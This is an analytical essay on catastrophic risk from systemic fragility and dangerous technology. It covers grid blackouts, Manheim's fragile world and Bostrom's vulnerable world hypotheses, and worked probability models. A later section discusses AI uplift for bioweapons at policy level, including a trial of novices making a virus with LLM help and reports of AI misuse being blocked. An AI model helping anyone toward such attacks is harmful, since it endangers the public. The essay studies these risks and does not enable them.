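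Before the first failure, the Nigerian grid was carrying a little over 4,000 megawatts for more than 200 million people, or less than 20 watts each. The Spanish grid was carrying about 500 watts per person. Many Nigerian homes and businesses have their own generators because they can't rely on the grid, so they are better prepared for a blackout than most in Spain. But generators are noisy, give off fumes and produce expensive power.

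On 22 July 2026, a large amount of power suddenly disconnected from the biggest grid in the United States. The voltage disturbance reached from Washington to Chicago and was centred on northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). The cause was unknown that day, but it may have involved a newer kind of connection, between data centres and the grid. Regulators were already studying how sudden drops in demand from data centres can destabilise a grid.

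### Why none of them came close to collapse

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of 10 percent of humanity, about 800 million people, as a rough yardstick for a global catastrophe. None of these failures came anywhere near that.

One reason is that most of the equipment survived. In the model of paired networks, a failed node never recovers, but most of the Iberian power stations were ready to restart once the grid could take their power. Technicians could repair the crashed computers by deleting one bad file. Recovery was also quick compared with how long people can manage without supplies. Al Fin worried that most cities hold only a few days' food, but the Iberian grid recovered in 16 hours.

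The failures also stopped at boundaries. When the lines to France disconnected, Spain lost outside support, but the rest of the European grid was undisturbed except in a small area of southern France. Computers without CrowdStrike's software kept working. These boundaries correspond to the weaker coupling that makes failure gradual in the models.

The outages are therefore good evidence against the strongest claims about fragility. *Fragility in human progress* (2025), an opinion article that uses the Iberian blackout as an example, argues that a failure in any major infrastructure "could immediately trigger an existential crisis". That blackout cut off the entire electricity supply of two countries without causing such a crisis. An outage would probably have to last much longer, or coincide with other disasters, to lead to collapse.

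Arnscheidt and colleagues emphasise that second possibility, arguing that the danger from a hazard depends on how vulnerable the global system is when it strikes. The same blackout could do far more harm during a war or a famine. They draw on Homer-Dixon, who argues that crises grow out of simultaneous stresses as well as chains of failures, and that the world's growing connections and shrinking diversity make both more likely. Their account offers a way to organise the problem but doesn't estimate the probability of collapse.

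We can't estimate that probability from having survived a few outages either. If the chance of a global collapse were 9 percent a year, the world would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting through 30 years without one. The record of the internet age therefore rules out only very high risks. David Manheim claims in his fragile world hypothesis that the risk is growing, but this record can't show whether he is right.

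Each recovery also depended on help from places the failure had not reached. Spanish engineers could draw power from France and Morocco, and fuel and spare parts could come from countries that still had electricity. A worldwide failure would leave no such help. Recovery would be hardest if the failure destroyed large transformers on several continents, because manufacturers can take years to deliver replacements and need electricity to build them.

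## Whether fragility builds up as technology advances

Engineers ended the recent outages within hours or days, so anyone who expects a technological collapse has to explain why future failures will be much worse. Manheim tries to do this in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), where he argues that if technological development continues indefinitely, systemic fragility will increase until "the possibility of a shock sufficient for complete collapse approaches certainty". Unlike Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, his doesn't require any single invention to be dangerous. Useful and harmless inventions can accumulate until a shock brings down everything that depends on them.

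Manheim's main example is farming. An old family farm needed a family to run it, a blacksmith and draft animals. Losing any of these would eventually stop the work, but a farmer could borrow from neighbours, who rarely suffered the same loss at the same time. A modern farm needs satellite positioning, chips from specialised factories and remote servers that help decide how much to water the crops. If the servers fail, farmers across a region may lose control of their irrigation on the same day. Manheim thinks the danger is probably not critical yet, but that dependence on such systems is growing and people can lose the ability to use the backups.

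For the hypothesis to hold, six things have to be true:

- In at least one critical system, such as farming, transport or communication, new technology keeps favouring efficiency over robustness.
- Resources never become so abundant that people can easily afford to make everything robust.
- Some weaknesses stay hidden until something fails.
- People can't replace complex systems with simpler ones, because the simpler ones no longer exist or other technology depends on the complex ones.
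- Failures are rare enough for systems to grow far beyond what anyone can maintain or replace before one happens.
- Failures set off other failures, or many systems depend on the same vulnerable part.

Manheim admits that these claims are uncertain but finds each plausible. He doesn't estimate their probabilities. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 percent. Some of them are probably more likely to be true if others are, which would raise that figure.

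### The arithmetic of essential parts

Manheim's simplest model is a system that needs every one of its parts. If part *i* has a chance *F*ᵢ of failing in a given year, and the parts fail independently, the chance that the system fails is

1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the chances that each part keeps working. If each part has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, a system with 100 parts fails with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent. With 1,000 parts, the probability is 63 percent.

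If each of the 1,000 parts has one independent backup, the chance that a part and its backup both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The system's chance of failing then drops to about 0.1 percent, roughly 630 times lower than before, even though it has twice as many parts.

Real backups often share a weakness with the original, such as the same software or the same fuel supplier. The table shows what happens to the 1,000-part system with backups if some failures hit both copies at once.

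| Share of failures that hit both copies | Chance that the system fails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 39% |
| All | 63% |

If just one failure in ten hits both copies, the system is about as risky as one with 100 parts and no backups.

The formula also doesn't show that risk rises over time, because parts can become more reliable. When failure rates are low, the system's risk is roughly the number of essential parts multiplied by the failure rate of each. A thousand parts that each fail 0.01 percent of the time are about as risky as a hundred that each fail 0.1 percent of the time. Fragility grows only if the number of essential parts rises faster than their failure rate falls.

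A system can also fail without society collapsing. Suppose a country has 1,000 farms, each with a 9.5 percent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about 95 fail in a typical year, and the country almost never loses more than 130. If they all depend on the same servers and fail together, the country loses every farm in 9.5 percent of years and none in the others. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the shared dependence causes a famine.

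Given enough time, collapse "approaches certainty" under any constant yearly risk. A civilisation with a 0.1 percent chance of collapse each year has a 63 percent chance of collapsing within a thousand years, even if it never becomes more fragile. Manheim's distinctive claim is that technology raises the risk. To have any chance of lasting forever, a civilisation has to keep reducing its yearly risk quickly enough. If the risk started at 1 percent and fell each year by a hundredth of its current value, the chance of never collapsing would be about 37 percent.

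### Why rich economies are steadier

Koren and Tenreyro (2013), in *Technological diversification*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Manheim. The two economists wanted to explain why growth rates fluctuate more in poor countries than in rich ones. In their model, firms become more productive by using more kinds of input, and each input has its own good and bad years. A firm can partly replace one input with another. An advanced steel producer, for example, can process iron ore of many qualities, so a shortage of the best ore hurts it less than it hurts a producer that can use only that ore.

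If a firm uses *n* inputs, and the productivity of each varies independently with variance *σ*², the variance of output per worker is roughly

*σ*²/*n*

A firm with 100 inputs is therefore a tenth as volatile as a firm with one, measured by the standard deviation. The table applies this idea and Manheim's formula to the same parts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing. In the last column, the inputs are perfectly interchangeable and each provides an equal share of output.

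| Number of inputs | Chance of a complete stop if all are essential | Standard deviation of output if they are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |

In a 2007 version of their paper, Koren and Tenreyro prove that volatility in their model tends to zero as income per person grows without limit. Like Manheim, they ask what happens if technology keeps advancing indefinitely. They reach the opposite conclusion because they assume that inputs can replace one another and that shocks to different inputs are largely separate.

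Diversification helps much less when shocks are correlated. If the correlation between any two inputs is *ρ*, the variance becomes *σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). With a correlation of only 0.1, a firm's volatility stays above about 32 percent of its level with one input, however many inputs it adds.

Fragility also depends on how evenly the economy uses its technologies. Koren and Tenreyro's measure of risk adds up the squares of each technology's share of output. Four technologies with equal shares score 0.25. If one accounts for 70 percent of output and the others for 10 percent each, the score is 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.5 for two equal technologies. When more firms adopt a technology that is already dominant, each of those firms becomes steadier, but the economy as a whole can become more volatile without any firm noticing it in its own accounts.

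Richer countries tend to have steadier growth. Koren and Tenreyro measured volatility as the standard deviation of annual growth within each decade from 1960 to 2000. A country with twice the income per person of another was about 15 percent less volatile, and when a country's own income doubled, its volatility fell by about 19 percent. The development of the financial system didn't explain this. But income accounted for only 13 percent of the variation in volatility between countries and decades, and peace or better government could make a country both richer and steadier. Diversification may also have limits. In *Diversification and Development*, Koren and Tenreyro report that poor countries spread their output over more sectors as they develop, but that this levels off at later stages.

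Deaths from natural disasters have fallen much further. The EM-DAT disaster database records an average of several hundred thousand deaths a year in the 1920s and 1930s and tens of thousands a year in recent decades, even though the world's population has roughly quadrupled. A few enormous famines and floods, mostly in China, account for much of the early total, so the size of the fall depends partly on the starting year. Still, warning systems, transport and food reserves have clearly saved many lives, and all of them add complexity.

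This is evidence against Manheim's premise that growing wealth will not pay for safety. He names one future in which it would, Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", where resources grow faster than people's demand for them, and contrasts it with Robin Hanson's scenario of human minds running on computers, where fierce competition uses up any surplus. Past growth falls between these two. People spent most of their new wealth on other things, but enough on safety to survive ordinary disasters more often.

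However, steady growth and fewer deaths don't refute the hypothesis, because Manheim expects failures to become rarer before they become catastrophic. Koren and Tenreyro's data also end before the financial crisis that began in 2007, which Manheim cites as a case where large, complex banks made the whole system riskier. The crisis fits his idea of a rare, connected failure, but output in the rich countries fell by only a few percent in the recession that followed, far short of a collapse.

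### Modules and diversity

If a system consists of units that work on their own, a failure can destroy part of it without destroying everything. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explains this with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus adds one part at a time, and if the phone rings before he finishes, the watch falls to pieces. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

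Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus then completes a watch in only about 43 of every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043). Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but he finishes a unit without interruption in about 90 percent of attempts. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora.

That estimate is somewhat high. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, the average number of steps needed to add *n* parts in a row is

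((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1)/*p*

Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps per unit, or 1,170 per watch, so the true ratio is about 2,000. Simon compared only the work lost in interrupted attempts, leaving out the ten steps in each of Hora's successful attempts.

Simon suggested that the same idea applies to empires. When Alexander the Great died, his empire broke into some of the large political units that had composed it, such as Macedonia, and did not break up further. Some complexity was lost, but people didn't have to rebuild government from the village up.

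Hora's modular method makes a watch easier to build and repair, but it doesn't make the finished watch more reliable. If all 1,000 parts are essential, the watch still stops when any one of them breaks. Modules protect a society only if, when one fails, the rest can still do something useful on their own.

They can also slow the spread of trouble. Simon describes a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If some cubicles start out hot and others cold, the temperature evens out within each room in hours but takes days to even out between rooms. He calls such a system nearly decomposable, because each room behaves almost independently in the short run. The border between Spain and France worked a little like a thick wall in the 2025 blackout, but no similar barrier slowed CrowdStrike's faulty file. Simon recognized this difficulty in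 1962, when he wrote that telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances.

He argues that modular systems are so common because they are the ones that have had time to evolve. This argument gives us some confidence in old institutions, but much less in a network that engineers built in the last twenty years.

Diversity can also protect a system. Manheim draws on the ecologist Buzz Holling's argument that an ecosystem gets much of its resilience from having many different species that can do the same job. If a disease kills one pollinating insect, another may survive because its body works differently. Holling, whose work on forests appeared in MacKenzie's article, distinguished two kinds of resilience. Engineering resilience is how quickly a system returns to normal after a disturbance, and ecological resilience is how large a disturbance it can absorb before it turns into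 a different kind of system.

Engineers usually install a second copy of the same machine as a backup, which protects against a worn-out part but not against a mistake in the design. Programmers go further and remove duplication, with standard practice being to replace two pieces of code that do the same task with one. The program then has fewer bugs and is easier to maintain, but any bug left in the shared code affects everything that uses it. Manheim notes that some designers use several different versions of a program, though this is uncommon.

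The main counterexample is computer networks, which keep working when individual machines fail because engineers designed them to. Manheim replies that planned resilience covers only the faults the planners expected. But evolution doesn't prepare species for everything either. Islands full of flightless birds were stable for a very long time until people brought rats. Natural diversity gives broader protection than an identical backup, but both can fail when something new happens.

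### Efficiency and unexpected shocks

*Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by Carlson and Doyle, presents a simple model of how protection against one danger increases exposure to another. A forest grows on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one square, and if that square has a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of squares with a living tree after the fire.

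If the trees stand at random, planting more of them eventually lowers the yield, because they join into one mass that can burn all at once. A planner can do much better by adding each new tree where it raises the expected yield most. This leaves lines of empty squares that act as firebreaks, and the yield rises above 90 percent. The planner puts many firebreaks where sparks are likely and few where they are rare, so most fires are small, but an occasional fire burns a very large block.

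A smaller invented example shows how much more can burn when a plan's assumptions are wrong. A forest has a western and an eastern half of 100 hectares each, 90 percent of fires start in the west, and the owner can afford to divide the forest into 20 blocks. The division that minimises the average area burned has 15 small blocks in the west and 5 large ones in the east. The average fire then burns 8 hectares, compared with 10 if each half has 10 blocks. If the climate changes and 90 percent of fires start in the east, the optimised forest loses 18.7 hectares per fire on average, while the evenly divided one still loses 10. If a firebreak between two of the optimised forest's eastern blocks has a gap, a single fire can burn 40 hectares.

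Carlson and Doyle's model behaves the same way. It is robust to the sparks it was designed for but very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected changes. They stress that the model does not realistically represent any particular system. As a remedy, they suggest planting somewhat fewer trees than would maximise yield. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, a critical response to their work, finds that designs that avoid total ruin greatly reduce the number of disastrously large fires. The owner of the invented forest could protect it against a change in the climate by accepting an extra 2 hectares of damage per fire.

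These results only partly support Manheim's premise about efficiency. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) also found a trade-off between robustness and performance, for networks whose parts respond in proportion to the signals they receive. People who have reached the limits of their technology must then give up some of one to get more of the other, but a new invention could still improve both. In *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), an early draft of his paper, Manheim gives fault-tolerant computing as an example of an invention that shifts the balance towards robustness.

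People often add complexity to make a system more robust. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that this is the main reason complexity arises in advanced technology and in living things, although the complexity can then create new weaknesses. According to *Degeneracy*, a paper about biological systems, evolution can favour a new component only if the conditions it protects against are more frequent and harmful than the ones it makes worse. In society, we have plenty of experience with ordinary storms and breakdowns but almost none with disasters that happen once in a thousand years, so we can easily accept a new component that helps with the ordinary problems but makes the rare disasters worse.

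Property losses from natural disasters may be an example of growing fragility. Carlson and Doyle cite a report that economic losses were rising because more people and infrastructure were concentrated in high-risk areas. Better protection against common floods can encourage people to build on a flood plain, where an exceptional flood then does more damage.

### Who pays for resilience

Even when people know how to make a system safer, they may have little reason to pay for it. Manheim argues that resilience is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they paid. A failing firm can lose no more than it is worth, but its failure may hurt many others.

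Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance of failing this year. A failure would cost it $10 million and cost the firms that depend on it another $90 million. A backup that removes the risk costs $300,000. The backup would save the company an average of only $100,000, so the company doesn't buy it. But it would save the company and the other firms a combined average of $1 million, more than three times its cost.

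Customers can sometimes solve this problem by paying more for a reliable supplier, and governments can require backups, as they require banks to hold capital. And the argument shows only that people buy too little safety, not that they buy less over time. A country that always spends half as much on flood defences as it should can still become safer every decade.

Manheim's more original argument is that moderate spending on safety can make the eventual failure worse. Firms fix the problems they can see, so there are fewer failures and fewer of the investigations that would have uncovered hidden weaknesses. Without those investigations, systems grow more complex and more closely connected, and the next failure does more damage. He calls this a "complexity overhang" in his 2018 draft.

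In the invented example below, the hidden dependencies in a system double every ten years until a failure exposes them and people fix them all. The damage from a failure is proportional to the number of hidden dependencies at the time, and a failure right after the fixes would do 1 unit of damage.

| Years between failures | Damage from each failure | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
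| 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 16 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 256 | 3.20 |

Some safety spending helps here, since failures every 10 or 20 years do less damage over time, on average, than failures every 5 years. Making failures rarer than that increases the average damage. This result assumes that hidden dependencies multiply. If they grew by a fixed number each year, rarer failures would always mean less damage over time, on average, although each failure would be larger. A single very large failure could also be worse than the average suggests if the society can't recover from it.

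The remedy is to look for weaknesses before they cause failures. Officers on aircraft carriers do this by rewarding people who report mistakes, and banks and power companies can rehearse failures. Whether such searches can keep up depends on how hard the weaknesses are to find.

Some shared weaknesses have been very hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. The car makers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but they hadn't looked that far back. Research that Manheim cites on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 percent of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further back. Spectre, a group of security flaws in computer processors, arose from a technique used in many products from different companies.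 The processors ran faster by guessing which instructions would come next, and all that did this were vulnerable to closely related attacks. A buyer who chose processors from two different makers could still have had the same weakness in both.

Dividing a system into modules makes the search easier. Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who has to find the whole combination at once needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average is only 500. Likewise, engineers can check systems one by one if the systems don't affect each other, but they can't check every combination of a thousand systems that do. Manheim accepts that better simulation and mathematical proofs of software safety might make hidden weaknesses much easier to find, in which case his hypothesis would fail.

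### Going back and starting again

Manheim's premise that older technology is hard to return to seems largely true. Farmers discard old machines, and the people who knew how to use them retire. An old program often won't run on a new computer without an emulator, which itself depends on the new computer. Manheim fears that by the time a serious weakness appears, society may be four or five steps past the last safe version of its technology.

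But people rarely need to go back that far. After the recent blackouts and the CrowdStrike failure, engineers restarted or repaired the systems they already had. Old technology becomes essential only if current technology can't restart, which could happen if two systems each need the other to start. In a 2018 draft, Manheim imagines a communications network where the rules for sending data depend on the rules for routing it, and the routing network can't start until data can be sent. Engineers could send the older software to every site by post, provided the telephone and postal systems didn't depend on the same network. People can find and break such loops in advance, for example by keeping some power stations that can start without outside electricity.

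Even a complete collapse might not kill everyone. Manheim thinks it implausible that a near-total loss of food supplies would wipe out every self-sufficient group. But he worries that shortages would develop gradually, giving desperate people and states time to find these groups and seize what they had. In a closely connected world, fewer groups could stay out of reach. He presents this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

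### Which complexity is dangerous

Adding a part to a system can make it safer or more fragile, and we can't tell which from the number of parts. The effect depends mostly on whether the system can work without the new part and whether the part fails at the same time as others.

| Change | Likely effect on fragility |
|---|---|
| A new step that everything else needs | Raises it, unless other parts become more reliable |
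| A different way to do the same job | Lowers it, as long as the two don't share a weakness |
| An identical backup | Lowers it for random breakdowns, but not for design flaws |
| One excellent supplier in place of many ordinary ones | Makes small failures rarer and widespread ones more likely |
| Boundaries between units that can work alone | Lower it, and make repairs easier |
| Protection designed for a known danger | Lowers it for that danger, but may raise it for others |

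One technology can belong in several rows. Satellite positioning makes a voyage safer by giving the captain another way to navigate. If captains stop carrying charts and ports start to rely on the same satellites, satellite positioning becomes an essential part that thousands of ships share. Voyages are then more fragile because the alternatives have disappeared, even though the satellites haven't changed. This may be the most common way for fragility to build up, since keeping an old skill costs money every year and seems pointless while the new method works.

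Manheim's hypothesis therefore describes one path a technological society could follow. He gives good reasons why firms tend towards it, especially the public-good problem and the attraction of a single efficient supplier. But he doesn't show that essential dependencies must keep growing faster than reliability and alternatives, and growth rates and disaster deaths suggest that they haven't done so for ordinary shocks. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* page gives a weaker version that needs much less proof, in which collapse is not inevitable but may deserve as much concern as extinction.

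The better test would be to count, over several decades, how many essential functions in critical systems have only one supplier, design or control system. If that number kept rising while outages became rarer, Manheim's fear that fragility is building up unnoticed would seem much better founded.

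## Collapse through misuse of technology

Manheim worries that useful inventions could become dangerous in combination. An older worry is that a single invention could cause collapse, either because somebody will use it to destroy or because many people will use it harmfully. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* article cites an early version from 1945, when Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must destroy itself. He thought the only way to prevent that destruction was to abolish war.

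In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks the same question about technology in general. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, and he thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

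Bostrom's main example is a world with "easy nukes", where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the imagined world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, couldn't have kept the discovery secret for long, because he would have had to tell his colleagues what he had found to persuade them not to publish. Governments couldn't have confiscated all the glass and batteries. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant police raids.

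Energy costs wouldn't have prevented nuclear bombs from being easy to make. Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton bomb costs only about $50,000. Nuclear bombs are hard to make because of the materials, and nobody knew that before physicists worked it out.

### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's full claim is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

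- States can't monitor people well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everybody opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are involved.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

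He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Such a disaster need not be a collapse in Tainter's sense, as Europe's survival of the Black Death shows.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He describes four types of vulnerability.

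| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives are enough | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike", where a nuclear power can destroy its rival's weapons by attacking first |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | "Worse global warming", where temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
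| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even careful, cooperative people miss | "Surprising strangelets", where a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |

The strangelet case would be an accident, and physicists consider its probability negligible. But experts have made large mistakes about new weapons. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

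The two middle types don't require anyone to want a catastrophe. During the Cold War, each superpower had submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack. If a new technology had made the submarines easy to find, each side would have had reason to strike first, for fear that the other would. In the climate example, people only need to want slightly more money. Bostrom suspects that half the world's population would take a harmful action if it saved them less than 1 percent of their income.

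### The arithmetic of spreading access

For the first type, the danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

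*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives a simple model of this second case. If *E* people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a chance *P* of doing so in a given year, the chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is

(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

If a million people could each destroy civilisation, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the risk of collapse that year would be 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

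*P* combines the chance that a person attacks, the chance that the attack would work against an unprepared world, and the chance that defences fail to stop it. The table varies one or two of these chances at a time.

| Case | Average catastrophes per year | Risk in one year | Risk in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million people have access, one in a million attacks each year, and every attack succeeds | 1 | 63% | Nearly 100% |
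| Half as many attack | 0.5 | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| One attack in ten would work | 0.1 | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
| One in ten would work, and defences stop 90% of those | 0.01 | 1% | 63% |
| One in ten would work, and defences stop 99% of those | 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Ten million people have access, and every attack succeeds | 10 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If a million people were able to cause a catastrophe, each person's yearly chance of doing so would have to be below one in ten billion to keep the risk over a century below 1 percent.

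The model assumes that the number of people able to carry out such an attack stays constant, which is unlikely while technology is improving. In the fifth case, civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 700 years. If the number of able people doubled every five years and nothing else changed, that period would fall to about 33 years. Every five years, defences would have to halve the share of attacks that get through to keep the risk constant.

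It also assumes that people act independently. Attackers copy one another, so attacks may come in clusters, and a single response to the first one could stop the rest. That would lower the yearly risk for the same average number of attacks. But a method that gets past the defences once may do so again.

Reducing the number of attackers helps less than the table suggests if nobody knows how many it takes to devastate civilisation. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers and the number needed is between one and 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Persuading half of them to give up prevents the disaster only if the number needed is above 500, which is about 10 percent likely. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

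### What AI has changed so far

AI could increase both the number of people able to attack and their chance of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best experiment on the chance of success, a randomised trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading large language models without the usual safety filters.

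Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A 1.4-fold increase would be small compared with the uncertainty in the model's other numbers. But everyone in the trial had a stocked laboratory and a reason to keep trying, so the trial couldn't show whether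 AI would lead more people to make the attempt.

A SecureBio and RAND analysis of the transcripts, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, found that the models also often gave wrong advice, so the novices lacked more than hands-on skill. Better models can correct wrong advice more easily than they can teach dexterity, which makes the trial weaker evidence about later models than it would be if dexterity had been the only problem. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

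Evidence on newer models comes mostly from written tests. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations that uses the same underlying system as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's biological and chemical capability as High, one level below the top. The model passed the company's thresholds for that level in three of four evaluations, after an adjustment that counts refusals as correct answers. OpenAI cautions that these tests don't fully measure the ability to cause biological harm. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was highly capable but showed no distinct jump in biology.

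In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates both GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its highest level. ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that individuals acting alone can now create cyberattacks that would not have been possible a year earlier. This is closer to the spread of access in the model, though a cyberattack does most of its damage through the systems that depend on the computers attacked.

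Scientists may need closer watching than novices. They can spot bad advice that would mislead a beginner, so AI might help them more. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. AI agents acting alone are a more distant concern. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

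### Who would press the button?

Very few people want to kill everyone. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a "doomsday button" within everybody's reach. To press it knowingly, a person would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. That rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and live in it afterwards.

Torres replies that a few people have wanted both to kill many others and to die themselves, such as the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 and then killed themselves. Causing a collapse would require less hatred than causing extinction. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a welder with a grudge against a Colorado town, destroyed one building after another with an armoured bulldozer, and nobody died except Heemeyer. Someone with a similar grudge against civilisation might try to wreck it without intending to kill anyone.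 Torres also thinks many more people could cause a disaster by mistake than would cause one on purpose.

Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure, and the rarity of such motives is a good reason to doubt it. But if the true figure were one in ten million, the yearly risk in the first case would still be 9.5 percent. The objection also doesn't apply to a nuclear first strike or severe global warming, which ordinary fear and self-interest are enough to cause.

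### Can defence keep up?

New technology can protect people as well as endanger them. Nielsen's example is fire, which is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. A disease is likewise less dangerous to people who are immune. He concludes that whether an invention is a "recipe for ruin" depends on the technology and institutions around it. An invention can therefore become a recipe for ruin, or stop being one, after it is made.

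Governments and companies now fund some of this protection. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, the research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends four layers: restricting access, screening the materials, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks.

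If each layer stopped 90 percent of the attackers who reached it, only one in 10,000 would get through all four. In the first case above, that would reduce the risk over a century from near certainty to about 1 percent. If each layer stopped only half, one in 16 would get through, and the risk would still be about 6 percent every year. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but an attacker clever enough to get past one is more likely than average to get past the next.

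Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, which he calls differential technological development. He adds that this won't be enough if attack has a permanent advantage over defense. Manheim argues that firms have too little reason to pay for protection. As a remedy, Nielsen suggests that governments might tax companies for the dangers their AI creates.

### Does anyone choose what to invent?

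Invention is less random than drawing balls from an urn, because people choose which research to fund and can often tell in advance that some directions are dangerous. If every draw had the same small chance of producing a black ball, people who kept drawing would be certain to get one eventually. Nielsen describes an alternative, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which capabilities that make civilisation's end nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear. He thinks many technologists assume this without argument.

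Bostrom accepts part of this criticism. He suggests giving the balls different textures, which offer clues about their colour, and imagining many rivals drawing them instead of one careful person. Having many rivals makes it harder to rely on people choosing to avoid dangerous technologies. If 100 laboratories each had an independent 2 percent chance of publishing a dangerous discovery, the chance that at least one would publish it is 87 percent.

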